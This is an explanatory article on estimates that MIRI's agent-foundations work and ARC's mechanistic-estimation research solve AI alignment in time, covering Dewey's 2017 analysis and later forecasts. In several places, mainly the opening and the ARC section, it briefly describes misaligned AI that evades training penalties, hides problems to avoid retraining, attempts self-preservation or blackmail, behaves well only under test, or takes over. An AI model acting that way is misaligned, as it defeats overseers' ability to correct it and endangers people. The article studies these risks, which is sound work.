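# Estimates of the chance that alignment theory succeeds before transformative AI

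## What is being estimated

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals that people intend, including systems more capable than the people in charge of them. Developers mostly shape a model by rewarding good behaviour and penalising bad behaviour in training. The model may learn to behave well, or it may get better at evading the penalty. Paul Christiano, executive director of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), argued in *Returning to ARC* (2026) that recent evidence increasingly points to the second outcome. A powerful enough system of this kind would have a reason to keep people from noticing the problem and retraining it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists possible early warnings from controlled experiments, including attempted self-preservation and blackmail.

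Researchers call the worst outcome loss of control, or AI takeover. Joe Carlsmith's *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* (2025) describes it as a world where rogue AIs have become the dominant actors and humans are powerless or dead. Takeover risk is the probability that misaligned AI permanently takes control from humanity. The concept is imprecise, and *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out that much of the literature never defines being in control.

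Most alignment research is experimental, but a smaller group of researchers hopes to solve the problem, or its hardest part, through theory. The two best-known attempts are the agent foundations work of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and the attempt by the Alignment Research Center (ARC) to explain neural networks mathematically. Since 2017, supporters, funders and critics have estimated the probability that such work will succeed in time. Their estimates differ partly because they disagree and partly because they were estimating the probability of different events.

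### What the two theories would contain

Agent foundations is the search for a mathematical account of how an ideal agent reasons, decides and pursues goals. MIRI first called the core of it highly reliable agent design (HRAD). Soares and Fallenstein set out the founding agenda in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (2014). They called a smarter-than-human system aligned if it reliably pursues beneficial goals, and they did not think good test results could justify confidence that a system would do so. In one of their examples, a search algorithm was given the task of building an oscillator, a circuit that produces a repeating signal. It instead turned tracks on the circuit board into a makeshift radio that amplified signals from nearby computers. A simulation of the board with only the relevant features would not have revealed this behavior.

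Their model of a good theory was computer chess. In 1950 Claude Shannon described ideal play as a search through the tree of possible games. No machine can finish the search, but the description gave programmers a way to understand why a practical shortcut might work. Soares and Fallenstein wanted the same for general intelligence, and split the job into four topics:

- **World-models.** The standard mathematical theory of learning, due to Ray Solomonoff, places the learner outside the world it observes. A real AI is part of that world, and computed by it.
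- **Decision theory.** An agent needs a sound way to choose when copies of it exist, or when others can predict what it will do.
- **Logical uncertainty.** Some facts follow from what an agent already knows but would take too long to work out. The agent still needs sensible probabilities for them.
- **Vingean reflection.** An agent that designs a smarter successor has to reason about it reliably without being able to simulate it.

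A finished theory would combine these pieces. In *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work*, Daniel Dewey (2017) pictured this as a full description, ignoring limits on computing power, of an AI that pursues some goal in the world, ideally with an explanation of why no other description would do. Dewey led technical AI safety grantmaking at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of the field.

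Not everyone defines success that way. In *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs*, Rice and Manheim (2022) identify four cases for work on agent foundations. The most modest is that it yields some useful insights. Another is "deconfusion", where researchers come to understand agency well enough to avoid basic mistakes, even if they never produce a precise theory. A more demanding case requires a theory precise enough to build one trustworthy agent from scratch. The most demanding requires a theory that can roughly predict the behavior of any agent, including an opaque neural network. Rice and Manheim compare the last two to the logical "there exists" and "for all", and the last is much harder to achieve. A probability that "agent foundations succeeds" is hard to interpret unless its author specifies which of the four counts as success.

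The Alignment Research Center (ARC) starts from the networks that companies already train, whereas in its earlier project, worst-case alignment, it looked for a training method with no plausible story of serious failure. Researchers normally learn how a network behaves by running it on many inputs and counting the results. ARC wants a mechanistic estimate, a prediction derived from the network's weights (the numbers that training adjusts). In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), Mike Winer's working rule is never to assume that behaviour you haven't seen resembles behaviour you have.

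Winer illustrates this with prime factors. Each whole number up to 2^30, about a billion, scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the task is to estimate the average score. Suppose someone checks 1,000 random numbers and finds 520 even cases and 480 odd ones (these counts are invented). The scores add up to 40, so the sampling estimate is 40/1,000, or 0.04, assuming the unchecked numbers look like the checked ones. A mechanistic estimator instead starts from an argument that the two cases should balance and that one number's score gives no information about another's. The same checks then move its estimate from zero to 40 divided by a billion, which is practically zero. Either assumption could be wrong. If so, ARC expects that someone can point out the structure behind the error and that the estimator can take it into account. ARC's heuristic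 arguments are step-by-step derivations, but they are weaker than proofs because they stay open to this kind of revision.

For AI, the goal is to catch rare disasters before they happen. A model that behaves well whenever it detects signs of a test will pass any number of tests. In Winer's account, ARC would watch a network during training, record new structure as it forms in the weights, and use that record to estimate how often the finished model would do something catastrophic. Developers would then train the model to lower that estimate, without needing to see a catastrophic example. By mid-2026 ARC had an estimator that beats sampling on average for one simple type of network with random weights. ARC conjectures that every architecture has an estimator at least as good as sampling (the Matching Sampling Principle). Trained networks are harder because training adds structure to their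 weights, and Winer concedes that ARC doesn't yet fully understand any non-trivial problem of that sort.

### Why back a long shot

Both programmes need a result that nobody has achieved before, and they need it before transformative AI arrives. Critics of HRAD doubt that a precise theory exists. Rice and Manheim cite the safety researcher Rohin Shah, who expects MIRI's theories to stay too imprecise to build on, and an earlier summary of Christiano's views, according to which the details of good reasoning may be messy. Christiano splits ARC's plan into two bets. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon was, and he rates that at less than 50-50.

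Successful alignment theory would provide protection if everything else fails. Christiano guesses there is a 20–30% chance that existing methods of alignment and control break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman, meaning better than people at nearly all intellectual work. He expects the world would then have months or years to find a replacement while dealing with many other emergencies. Theory done in advance might be the only replacement available.

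Philanthropists commonly judge such bets by expected value. Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving* compares a $1 million grant that is certain to prevent 500 deaths with one that has a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 and a 90% chance of doing nothing. Both have the same expected value. In 2016 the funder, then called Open Philanthropy, was already willing to back work "more than 90% likely to fail" if the expected value was high enough. So a low chance of success is not enough reason to reject a research programme. However, Coefficient Giving suspects that its own models are too optimistic more often than not, which is a practical reason to prefer the safer grant.

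### Four events that go by the name of success

An alignment theory can lower takeover risk only if researchers complete it, it applies to the AI that companies build, and those companies use it. Even then, using it may not reduce the risk.

Estimates differ in the deadline they set for completing alignment theory. Older estimates mostly use the arrival of transformative AI, which *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) defines roughly as AI that brings about a transition at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution. That is a very high bar, and *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"* (Muehlhauser, 2019) reports that most people who encountered the definition misunderstood it. In 2026, Christiano instead used the point at which broadly superhuman AI makes ARC's researchers obsolete. A theory completed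 between these two points would meet only the later deadline.

HRAD looks most vulnerable to doubts about applicability. In 2000, Marcus Hutter described AIXI, an idealised agent that learns and acts in any computable environment. AIXI is fully defined mathematically, but critics say it has had little bearing on real AI systems. ARC's theory is about neural networks from the start, and Christiano's definition of success already requires that the methods work on models trained on real-world data. Doubts about whether ARC's theory will apply to real systems are therefore doubts about whether ARC can finish it.

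Whether developers use an alignment method depends largely on what researchers call the alignment tax, the extra time and money that safety requires. A developer racing its competitors may refuse to accept it. If a method makes training much slower, the companies that most need it could be the last to adopt it.

The first three events fit into one formula:

P(solved in time) = P(complete before the deadline) × P(applies, given complete) × P(used, given it applies)

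The second and third factors are estimates of conditional probabilities, which assume that the earlier steps have already happened. Multiplying the factors is therefore valid even when the steps depend on one another. In a made-up example, a theorist gives her theory a 0.3 chance of being complete in time, a 0.4 chance of applying if complete, and a 0.5 chance that developers use it if it applies. The product is 0.06.

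| Question | Calculation (invented numbers) | Her answer |
|---|---|---|
| Will you finish before the deadline? | 0.3 | 30% |
| If you finish, will the theory apply to the AI that companies build? | 0.4 | 40% |
| If you finish, will the theory apply and will developers use it? | 0.4 × 0.5 | 20% |
| Will your theory solve the problem in time? | 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.5 | 6% |

She holds the same views in every row, but if one interviewer prints "30%" and another prints "6%", a reader who sees only the numbers will think she became five times more pessimistic. Published estimates also have conditions that are just as easily left out. One of Dewey's estimates applies to the case where HRAD "reached a high level of maturity" and researchers had done relatively little other alignment work, which is close to the third row of the table.

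The formula gives no credit for partial results, but according to the case for deconfusion, an unfinished theory could still prevent mistakes. Parts of a programme can also substitute for one another. Alignment Research Center's *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* notes that some of the center's problems require solving every subproblem, while others require solving only one. When there are several routes, the product for a single route underestimates the programme's chance of success.

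### Risk reduction at the margin

Even a theory that developers use may not lower takeover risk much. Carlsmith allows that someone could solve the alignment problem in his sense and still not prevent a takeover, because a rogue AI is already loose or because the actor with the solution has too little power compared with more reckless ones. The risk might also have been small without the theory, because ordinary methods would have been enough.

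A funder or a researcher choosing a job needs a different estimate, the reduction in takeover risk from additional work. This is roughly the increase in the chance of success multiplied by the fall in takeover risk that success would bring. In the invented example, if one more year of work raised the theorist's 6% to 7%, and success would cut takeover risk from 20% to 10%, that year would reduce the risk by 0.01 × 10 percentage points, or 0.1 points. Two people with the same beliefs could therefore answer 6% and 0.1 points because they were estimating different quantities.

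Christiano puts ARC's chance of achieving its most ambitious goals at about 10%. Separately, he thinks ARC's work over the next few years, including its smaller benefits, reduces risk by "a couple percent", for example from 20% to 19.6%. That is a relative reduction of 2%, or 0.4 percentage points in absolute terms.

Christiano doesn't publish the steps from a 10% chance of success to his figure of 0.4 points. If success removed all of a 20% risk, and was equally likely in dangerous and safe worlds, a 10% chance of it would lower the risk by 2 points, which is an upper bound. His figure may be only a fifth of that because success would presumably leave some risk in place, and because part of the 10% might remain if ARC did less now and others, or AI systems, did the work later. Two people who accept his 10% could still disagree several-fold about the value of another year, depending on how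 much of the work they expect to happen anyway.

### Why the odds of catastrophe are a different number

Many AI researchers have given a "P(doom)", an overall probability that AI ends in catastrophe. A P(doom) of 20% doesn't imply an 80% chance that alignment research works, because humanity could also survive for other reasons. *AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, models four ways humanity could survive: AI stops improving for technical reasons, humanity bans it, powerful AI turns out to have goals that don't lead it to destroy us, or people reliably detect and disable the dangerous systems. In this model, P(doom) is the chance that all four fail, found by multiplying the chance of each failure given the failures before it.

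One of their imagined forecasters gives each layer a 50% chance and arrives at a P(doom) of 6.25%. Another also gives alignment 50%, but gives the technical plateau 10%, the ban 20% and oversight 40%, for a P(doom) of 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 21.6%. Their totals differ more than threefold even though they give alignment the same chance, so a reader can't recover the 50% from either total. P(doom) here also differs from takeover risk, because it covers a few thousand years and excludes cases where AI holds political power but people keep a good deal of personal autonomy.

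The alignment layer is much wider than any research programme, because powerful AI might have acceptable goals through ordinary training or luck even if MIRI's and ARC's theories are both unfinished. Christiano's estimates show how easily a method's success can be confused with the eventual outcome. He gives a 20–30% chance that existing methods break down, which is close to his overall probability of takeover, and he calls the similarity "a bit coincidental". The two probabilities could differ because developers could apply adequate methods badly, or because someone could find another approach in time if existing methods broke down.

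## Open Philanthropy's 10 per cent estimate of 2017

Daniel Dewey gave the most fully explained early estimate of MIRI's prospects in his 2017 essay, *My current thoughts on MIRI's “highly reliable agent design” work*. He estimated about a 10% chance that highly reliable agent design (HRAD), once mature, would significantly help researchers build aligned AI. Other Open Philanthropy staff, technical advisors and MIRI staff commented on a first version, and many disputed its arguments or probabilities. Dewey thought it very likely that parts of the essay were wrong, but he couldn't tell which.

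### The 2016 review

Much of Dewey's evidence came from a review that Open Philanthropy ran in 2016 while deciding how much money to give MIRI. Open Philanthropy described the procedure on its page for the resulting grant. MIRI submitted five recent HRAD results that it considered noteworthy. Four concerned logical uncertainty, and one concerned programs that reason about computations like themselves. Two of four technical advisors (Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei) read each of the four written papers. Seven computer science professors and one graduate student also wrote reviews. The fifth result, a method called logical induction, was still confidential, so only Dewey and Christiano assessed it.

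Most reviewers therefore missed the connection between two papers on logical uncertainty, which mattered to MIRI. Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, agreed that neither paper was particularly compelling on its own. One gave a method that respects logical relationships, so that claims known to exclude each other never get probabilities adding up to more than 1. The other gave a method that learns from patterns. After processing enough digits of π, for example, it should give some distant digit the same probability of being a 5 as of being a 3, even without a proof that the digits are evenly spread. The simplest ways of achieving these two properties turned out to conflict, and MIRI's attempts to reconcile them led to logical induction.

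According to Open Philanthropy's summary, the reviewers found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". After talking to its advisors, Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The exception was a paper by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar on self-reference in theorem-proving software, which its external reviewer considered technically impressive. The advisors generally doubted that solving MIRI's problems would be crucial for reducing risk. They strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years. Open Philanthropy published the reports on three of the papers in *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016).

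MIRI had expected lukewarm reviews. Nate Soares, then its executive director, sent Open Philanthropy his predictions before the reviews began. For one of the logical uncertainty papers, he gave external reviewers a 20% chance of answering "good", 60% "meh" and 20% "bad". For the other, he gave "good" an 8% chance. He gave "good" a 10% chance for the Fallenstein and Kumar paper, which received the best reviews.

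These predictions weaken the reviews as evidence, because a bad review means little if good work would have received one too. Suppose a reviewer rates sound work "good" 20% of the time and weak work "good" 10% of the time (the 10% is invented). Sound work then gets a lower rating 80% of the time, and weak work 90% of the time. Someone who was 50% confident that the work was sound should drop only to 47% after one such lower rating.

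Soares said he would be quite surprised if anyone found errors other than typos in the second logical uncertainty paper. An external reviewer then found several gaps in its proofs and concluded that the proofs as written did not establish the results, though they could probably be repaired. Soares conceded that the proof was "a bit lax", and MIRI published clarifications.

### From 25% to 20%

Dewey published four figures, two of them with question marks:

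| Figure | What it refers to |
|---|---|
| 25%? | HRAD produces a description of good reasoning that researchers can usefully apply to advanced AI |
| 20% | Mature HRAD significantly helps researchers build aligned AI, if they do relatively little other alignment research |
| 75%? | Other research, especially "learning to reason from humans", looks more promising than HRAD |
| 10% | Mature HRAD significantly helps, after allowing for that other research |

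The 25% reflects Dewey's doubts about what he called complete axiomatic descriptions, meaning sets of axioms that fully capture some aspect of reasoning. He had found no case of anyone using one to fix, explain or design a real AI system. He could report only that two accomplished machine learning researchers found AIXI, the obvious candidate, a useful source of inspiration. He would have expected some early HRAD result to apply to the AI of 2017 if HRAD were going to apply to advanced AI.

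He also suspected that ideal descriptions would demand too much computation, so engineers would have to use approximations, which might lose the properties that made the ideal attractive. He had gathered no evidence on this. Even an accurate description might not help. For instance, someone might prove that a neural network approximates Solomonoff's ideal learner and still learn nothing about how the network works or how it might fail.

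Much of the remaining 25% came from the possibility that advanced AI wouldn't look much like the systems of 2017. Dewey didn't know how to gather much evidence about that, but he said that attempts to use HRAD on existing systems could raise his estimate. In the comments he suggested AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, because it has to estimate the outcome of game trees that are too large to compute in full. That is a form of logical uncertainty, and HRAD might help researchers understand how such a system could fail.

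Dewey's second concern was that HRAD had few strong advocates among AI researchers. He expected outsiders to recognise good basic science even if they didn't share its style. He accepted that some of the indifference came from MIRI's position outside academia and its unusual way of writing. But the reviewers had mostly described the papers accurately, and researchers had taken up other topics that MIRI proposed, such as how to specify human values and how to keep an AI correctable. So it seems unlikely that researchers rejected HRAD only because it came from MIRI.

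Dewey saw one good counterexample in MIRI's decision theory. The few philosophers he knew to have evaluated it seriously thought well of it, and he was fairly sure it was a significant advance, yet it had won few advocates among professional philosophers. The same could have happened with HRAD and AI researchers, but he knew of no comparable group of AI experts who had studied HRAD and been impressed. Rob Bensinger of MIRI had offered some evidence of expert approval in a public online question-and-answer session in October 2016 (MIRI, 2016). He said that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson considered logical induction important, and that a leading AI conference had accepted another MIRI result. He also acknowledged that no leading decision theorist had publicly endorsed MIRI's decision theory.

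Applicability had brought Dewey's estimate to 25%, and the lack of advocates lowered it only slightly, to about 20%, even though he called the advisors' opinion probably his biggest single piece of evidence about advocates. One explanation is that the 25% already covered the advisors' main complaint, which was that HRAD wouldn't apply to systems like today's.

### From 20% to 10%

The 20% assumes that researchers do little other alignment work. Dewey thought they would do a lot. He was most hopeful about an approach he called learning to reason from humans, which was based heavily on Christiano's writing. Developers would train a system to reason in ways that match human demonstrations or win human approval, so a very harmful decision would have to result from a series of steps that people endorsed. The system would also check with people in unfamiliar situations or when it was unsure of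 their approval.

Dewey's case for this approach was that it doesn't need a perfect model of human values. He quoted Christiano's argument that even a vague understanding of people is enough to know that they would not approve of being killed. A system that starts out roughly right will ask questions and avoid manipulating its users, which should correct its remaining errors. The approach also suited existing machine learning. If it turned out to need HRAD, Dewey thought that failures in earlier, weaker systems would probably reveal the need in time. He accepted that some failures would come without this warning because they appear only in very capable systems.

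He did not go above 75% for three reasons. Learned reasoning rules might make it much harder to build an aligned system far more capable than people. Parts of HRAD, such as logical uncertainty, might prove necessary for reliability. His arguments were also loose, with little research behind them.

If the 75% were the chance that other research makes HRAD unnecessary, the last step would be a multiplication:

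0.20 × (1 − 0.75) = 0.05

Dewey's estimate was 10%, twice the result of this calculation, so he can't have reached it this way. He didn't explain his reasoning, but at least two sets of assumptions would give about 10%. HRAD might still help a little where the rival approach works. If its chance of helping is 20% where the rival fails and about 7% where it works, the total is 0.25 × 0.20 + 0.75 × 0.07, or roughly 10%. Alternatively, HRAD might help only where the rival fails, with a 40% chance of doing so, which gives 0.25 × 0.40, or 10%. Dewey did say that finding serious problems with learning from humans would make him more optimistic about HRAD. The 10% is best read as an overall judgement compatible with several sets of beliefs.

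Some commenters thought Dewey had been too generous to Christiano's approach. One argued that it might look better only because far fewer people had criticised it. Christiano replied that his proposals were concrete enough to criticise easily, and that MIRI's approach would eventually face many of the same problems. Dewey added that he found Christiano's reasons much easier to understand than MIRI's. The commenter wasn't persuaded, and suspected that the reasons seemed simple because nobody had yet forced Christiano to deal with the hard cases, such as how an AI that avoids techniques its overseer dislikes could compete with one that uses them.

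Another complaint was that the four advisors might share a blind spot, because all of them had a background in machine learning or favoured alignment methods based on it. A second commenter answered that nobody outside MIRI knew its work better than Christiano, who had started out on MIRI's approach. Open Philanthropy had noted that Christiano, who had thought about these questions the longest, tended to be the most optimistic of the four about MIRI. Both observations make simple bias a less convincing explanation, but they also suggest that advisors with more background in the subject might have judged HRAD more favourably.

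### Why the estimate did not go lower

Despite these objections, Dewey kept his estimate at 10%, partly out of respect for the people who disagreed with him. He considered MIRI's researchers thoughtful and dedicated, with a good record of thinking about risks from AI, and some of them were far more optimistic about HRAD. He thought it would be a mistake to give only a 1% chance that their views were closer to the truth than his.

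Suppose, for example, that a sceptic going by their own arguments puts HRAD's chance of helping at 5%, but allows a 10% chance that MIRI is right, in which case HRAD's chance of helping is 60%. The combined estimate is 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.6, or 10.5%, and more than half of that comes from the possibility that MIRI is right. Dewey gave no such breakdown, but he did say that MIRI's optimism significantly raised the lowest credence he was willing to hold.

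### The missing probability

The 10% estimate is conditional on HRAD reaching maturity, so it doesn't account for the probability that MIRI gets that far before advanced AI arrives. Dewey never published an estimate of that probability. If it were, hypothetically, 30%, the chance that HRAD matures in time and then significantly helps would be 0.3 × 0.1, or 3%. The 2016 review found "relatively limited progress" on the agenda, which is a reason to doubt that maturity was close, but it doesn't give a probability.

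HRAD could "significantly help" without solving alignment, for example by contributing one important part of a solution that researchers mostly built by other means. Quoting the 10% as the chance that agent foundations solves alignment in time therefore overstates Dewey's estimate of MIRI's prospects in two ways, by leaving out the maturity condition and by replacing "help" with "solve".

### Soares's reply

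Soares replied in the comments under Dewey's essay. He did not give his own probability. He called Dewey's account of the case for HRAD a decent summary but corrected it in two places.

Dewey had written that even minor design mistakes were likely to cause catastrophic misalignment. Soares did not expect AI code to be free of bugs or proven safe, and he thought the most likely result of a serious flaw was a system that didn't work. He worried instead about choices that look small early on but later make a system extremely hard to align. He compared them to a decision in the early 1970s about how the C programming language marks the end of a piece of text, which was still a major source of security holes decades later.

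Dewey had also presented HRAD as protection against unknown problems, but Soares said that MIRI mostly had foreseeable ones in mind, such as a system with an incentive to mislead its programmers. He expected that understanding how a system reasons would make many failures easier to deal with, in the way that probability theory helps engineers understand machine learning methods that they didn't derive from it. He didn't expect each piece of theory to prevent one particular failure. He thought AIXI had little influence because it combined ideas that the field was already using, which would make its record weaker evidence about HRAD than Dewey supposed.

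A year earlier, in his comments on the reviews, Soares guessed that both sides gave similar odds that people would, by default, have a principled understanding of how the first smarter-than-human systems reason. He thought the deeper disagreement was over how hard alignment would be without that understanding, and over whether basic research could change which kind of AI comes first.

Both points affect Dewey's figures. If alignment is very hard without a theory, then 75% is much too high for learning from humans, and most of the last step from 20% to 10% disappears. The other point affects the 25%, because Dewey assumed that HRAD would have to fit the design of future AI, whereas Soares hoped that a good theory would lead developers to build systems it could describe. Soares's comments give little evidence that a small institute could redirect the field in this way. He said his side of the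 argument rested largely on mathematical intuitions that were hard to convey.

### Which kind of success Dewey was judging

The four cases for HRAD that Rice and Manheim set out in 2022 help explain why the two men seemed to be arguing about different things. Dewey's 25% concerns a complete description of good reasoning. Rice and Manheim read him as mainly attacking the case for precise specification, where a theory is exact enough to build one trustworthy agent, by arguing that such a theory wouldn't help in practice. They think he may also have had in mind the more ambitious case, where a theory predicts the behaviour of any agent, but they found no MIRI researcher who had defended it.

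MIRI's staff more often argued for deconfusion, and Rice and Manheim quote Soares's reply to Dewey as an example. They also quote Abram Demski, a MIRI researcher who in 2018 didn't believe there was one true theory of rationality to find. He worked on agent foundations because AI safety seemed "fairly hopeless" while researchers were so confused about what intelligence and agency are. Dewey's doubts about complete descriptions are a weak objection to that reason for doing the work. But MIRI's position wasn't uniform, since Demski wrote in 2020 that he expected people to be able to build agents from the ground up at some point.

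A commenter on Dewey's essay suggested an intermediate role for HRAD. Programmers use temporal logic to state requirements for software with many simultaneous processes, for example that a process that requests a resource will eventually get it. The logic leaves most of the program undescribed, but it prevents a class of errors that are otherwise hard to avoid. HRAD might do the same for a few properties of an AI. The 25% estimate for applicability may be too low if that counts as significant help, because Dewey was looking for something more complete.

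Deconfusion also has critics. According to Rice and Manheim, Rohin Shah objects that an imprecise theory can't support the several layers of further work between a theory of agency and a working AI. Richard Ngo pointed out that research on machine learning safety also makes people less confused, so HRAD may not be the best way to reduce confusion. Rice and Manheim conclude that HRAD deserves top priority only if alignment matters, machine learning approaches to safety are unlikely to succeed, and at least one of the three stronger cases holds. Dewey accepted the first condition but thought the second was probably false, so a better argument for deconfusion would not have been enough to persuade him that HRAD should come first.

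### What the estimate meant for funding

Open Philanthropy had already given MIRI $500,000 in 2016, which MIRI (2016) announced as its largest grant to date. Open Philanthropy had considered amounts from nothing to $1.5 million a year, the last of which would have paid for four to six more full-time researchers. It gave less than that mainly because it had doubts about MIRI's research. It still made a grant because it was unsure of its own assessment, because MIRI might bring more technical people into the field, because MIRI had been early to describe the alignment problem in detail, and because MIRI's staff had put a lot of time into the review.

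A year later Dewey was ambivalent about funding an expansion of MIRI's HRAD work. He expected most of the value of safety grants at that stage to come from training people who understood both machine learning and long-term risk, and HRAD was poor at attracting them. But other funders and researchers were likely to neglect HRAD, and MIRI could have used more money immediately. He gave the work a 10% chance of mattering, and on that basis was "excited to support at least some" of it. He wanted enough research to test whether HRAD applied to advanced AI and to give other researchers a chance to become advocates. He judged MIRI's existing size about right for that.

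One commenter, whose own estimate was higher, argued that even at 10% the right number of researchers would be "as many as are available", given what was at stake. Dewey, by contrast, was comparing HRAD with other uses of the same money and people. His estimate doesn't decide between these positions because it doesn't include how much an extra researcher would raise the odds. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017) reports that the funder increased its support later in 2017 after an outstanding machine learning researcher praised logical induction, although the balance of its advisors' views still left it sceptical.

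### What MIRI said about its own odds before 2020

MIRI's staff rarely gave numbers. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a senior researcher there, refused to give one in a 2013 online discussion, *How does MIRI know it has a medium probability of success*. He said that people sometimes do the impossible, and added, "I don't know how to estimate the probability of that". He thought donors could compare organisations by relative plausibility, without absolute probabilities, and he regarded the question as a trap that made anyone who answered it look arrogant. Others replied that donors choosing between several projects do need such estimates, and that founders are often overconfident. One participant recalled him saying something like it would be hard to do top research on the problem while estimating a 1% chance of success, which would have given him a motive to avoid a low number even if it was accurate.

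Yudkowsky was clearer that the odds were not tiny than about what they were. Critics had compared donating to MIRI with Pascal's wager, the argument that a large enough reward justifies acting on even a tiny chance. In *Being Half-Rational About Pascal’s Wager is Even Worse* he wrote that building a life on odds of 1 in 10,000 almost never works out, however big the prize. In *PASCAL’S WAGER IS DEFINED BY LOW PROBABILITIES NOT BY LARGE PAYOFFS* he promised to disown any argument for MIRI that gave aligned AI no more than a 1 in 2,000 chance of saving the world.

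The argument in dispute came from a recorded talk, and it multiplied four probabilities:

- 80% that people eventually build advanced AI
- 80% that such an AI would kill everyone if it had no safeguards
- 40% that people manage to create safeguards
- 30% that current work is the reason they manage it

The product is 7.7%, given as 7% in the talk. Yudkowsky said he did not necessarily agree with the total, so it should not be treated as his estimate. He considered the 30% arguably too low, because MIRI had begun when almost nobody was working on the problem. His opponent thought it far too high, since it requires that humanity survives with the organisation's work and dies without it. The first two factors concern only the danger. Without them, the chance that current work is what saves humanity, given that the danger is real, is 0.4 × 0.3, or 12%. This is close to Dewey's 10% only by coincidence,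 because Dewey assumed a mature theory and estimated the chance that it would help, while the talk covered any current safety work that made the difference between survival and extinction.

Soares came closest to giving a number of his own in the October 2016 question session, when someone asked MIRI why it still believed it had a "medium" chance of success. He traced the word to old debates about Pascal's mugging, a puzzle in which a stranger demands money and claims there is a tiny chance that something enormous depends on it. In those debates, people used "medium" to separate odds like 1% or 10% from odds small enough to ignore. He said MIRI's own odds of ensuring that the first human-level AI designs would be easy to align were not "stellar", but he was comfortable putting them above 1%. He guessed that humanity as a whole had a fairly low probability of success, with wide error bars.

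A floor of 1% is compatible with Dewey's estimate. If HRAD had even a 10% chance of maturing in time, Dewey's 10% would give a 1% chance that it matured and significantly helped. Soares's event was more demanding in that it required the first designs to be easy to align, but it also counted anything MIRI achieved outside HRAD.

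## How MIRI and other agent-foundations researchers rated their chances from 2020 to 2026

Soares's floor of 1% was for MIRI's own chances, but he has also estimated humanity's. In 2014 the *Financial Times* reported that he saw only a 5% chance of building adequate safeguards into advanced AI. His estimate rose to at least 10% after a conference in Puerto Rico, where some key people in AI impressed him with their grasp of the problem. It fell again when the political situation got worse and he decided that those people understood less than he had thought. These figures cover every route to safe AI, so the chance that MIRI's theory would save humanity must have been lower.

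Christiano was much more hopeful. *Why AI risk might be solved without additional intervention from longtermists*, an issue of the Alignment Newsletter from the start of 2020, reports that he thought AI risk reduced the expected value of the future by about 10%, and that a concerted effort could cut the loss to 5%. In his view, it would be enough if there were no serious problem, if a little effort solved it, or if people agreed not to build dangerous systems. He also believed that clean algorithmic problems are usually either solvable within 10 years or provably impossible. This is encouraging for theorists only once somebody has stated the problem cleanly, and much of agent foundations was an attempt to do that.

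### The research push that "largely failed"

In 2017 MIRI started a new research programme, most of it unpublished, which became its largest focus. It aimed to find a practical basis for AI that people could align, without relying on gradient descent, the repeated small adjustments by which developers train neural networks. In December 2019 MIRI still felt it was making "steady progress", though it was disappointed by the concrete results.

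A year later, in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. He had lost hope partly because he thought the work was moving too slowly, given how soon artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI with the full range of human intellectual abilities) might arrive and how hard alignment looked. He gave no probability of success. Money was not the problem, since MIRI expected to spend slightly over $7.4 million that year and felt well enough supported to skip its winter fundraiser. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) announced a search for approaches with "better odds" of solving alignment.

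Soares was unsure whether the researchers had carried out the project badly, the subject was too difficult, or the underlying theory was wrong. Another team might still succeed if the problem was bad execution, but everyone's odds should be lower if the subject was too difficult. Outsiders could do little to settle the question because MIRI had kept the research private. Many at MIRI, including Soares, still had some hope in the underlying theory, and a few people stayed on to try to rescue the projects.

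MIRI later explained that it was cutting back only the 2017 programme, not giving up on agent foundations. The public work it found most interesting in 2020 came from the older agent-foundations tradition. Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames drop the usual assumption that an agent has a fixed boundary with its environment, and instead let the boundary depend on how one divides up the situation. Infra-Bayesianism, by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, deals with a reasoner whose hypotheses may all be false. Abram Demski picked out several of his own essays as marking an important shift in perspective. None of these researchers gave odds of success for this work in the update.

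Soares and Yudkowsky, MIRI's leaders, lost faith in their own research programme without becoming more hopeful about other people's proposals, so their overall estimate of the chance of success fell.

### Yudkowsky's reasons for despair

In September 2021 Yudkowsky answered questions from a group of mostly anonymous participants, and MIRI published the transcript that November as *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions* (2021). He again gave no number, but he called the situation "incredibly grim" and did not think hard work alone could fix it. His remaining hope was a "miracle", meaning a surprise that showed part of his picture of the world was wrong in a helpful way.

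Asked whether the main obstacle was technical or social, he said technical. He expected whoever built AGI first to have a lead of three months to two years, and at least one of the developers who then caught up to be reckless. The leader could prevent disaster only by using an AGI powerful enough to stop the others, and aligning it would take longer than the lead lasted. He thought cooperation among a handful of companies wouldn't change this. By this argument, an alignment theory is useful only if it is nearly finished before the first AGI exists.

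Yudkowsky didn't think careful training could replace theory. If developers train a weak system to answer that 2 + 2 = 5 in certain contexts and then make it far more capable, its general grasp of arithmetic will probably override the special case. He expected the same of a system trained not to manipulate people, because the skills that make it good at planning would generalise better than its training against manipulation. Developers couldn't correct the mistake with more training if the first serious example killed them.

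Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher who put his hopes in mathematical proof, wanted hardware that would check a safety proof before running any AI software. Yudkowsky asked what the proof would show. Engineers can prove limits on the rounding errors in a neural network's calculations, but Yudkowsky said, "It wasn't floating-point error that was going to kill you". Nobody knew how to work out what a system was trying to do from facts about enormous lists of numbers.

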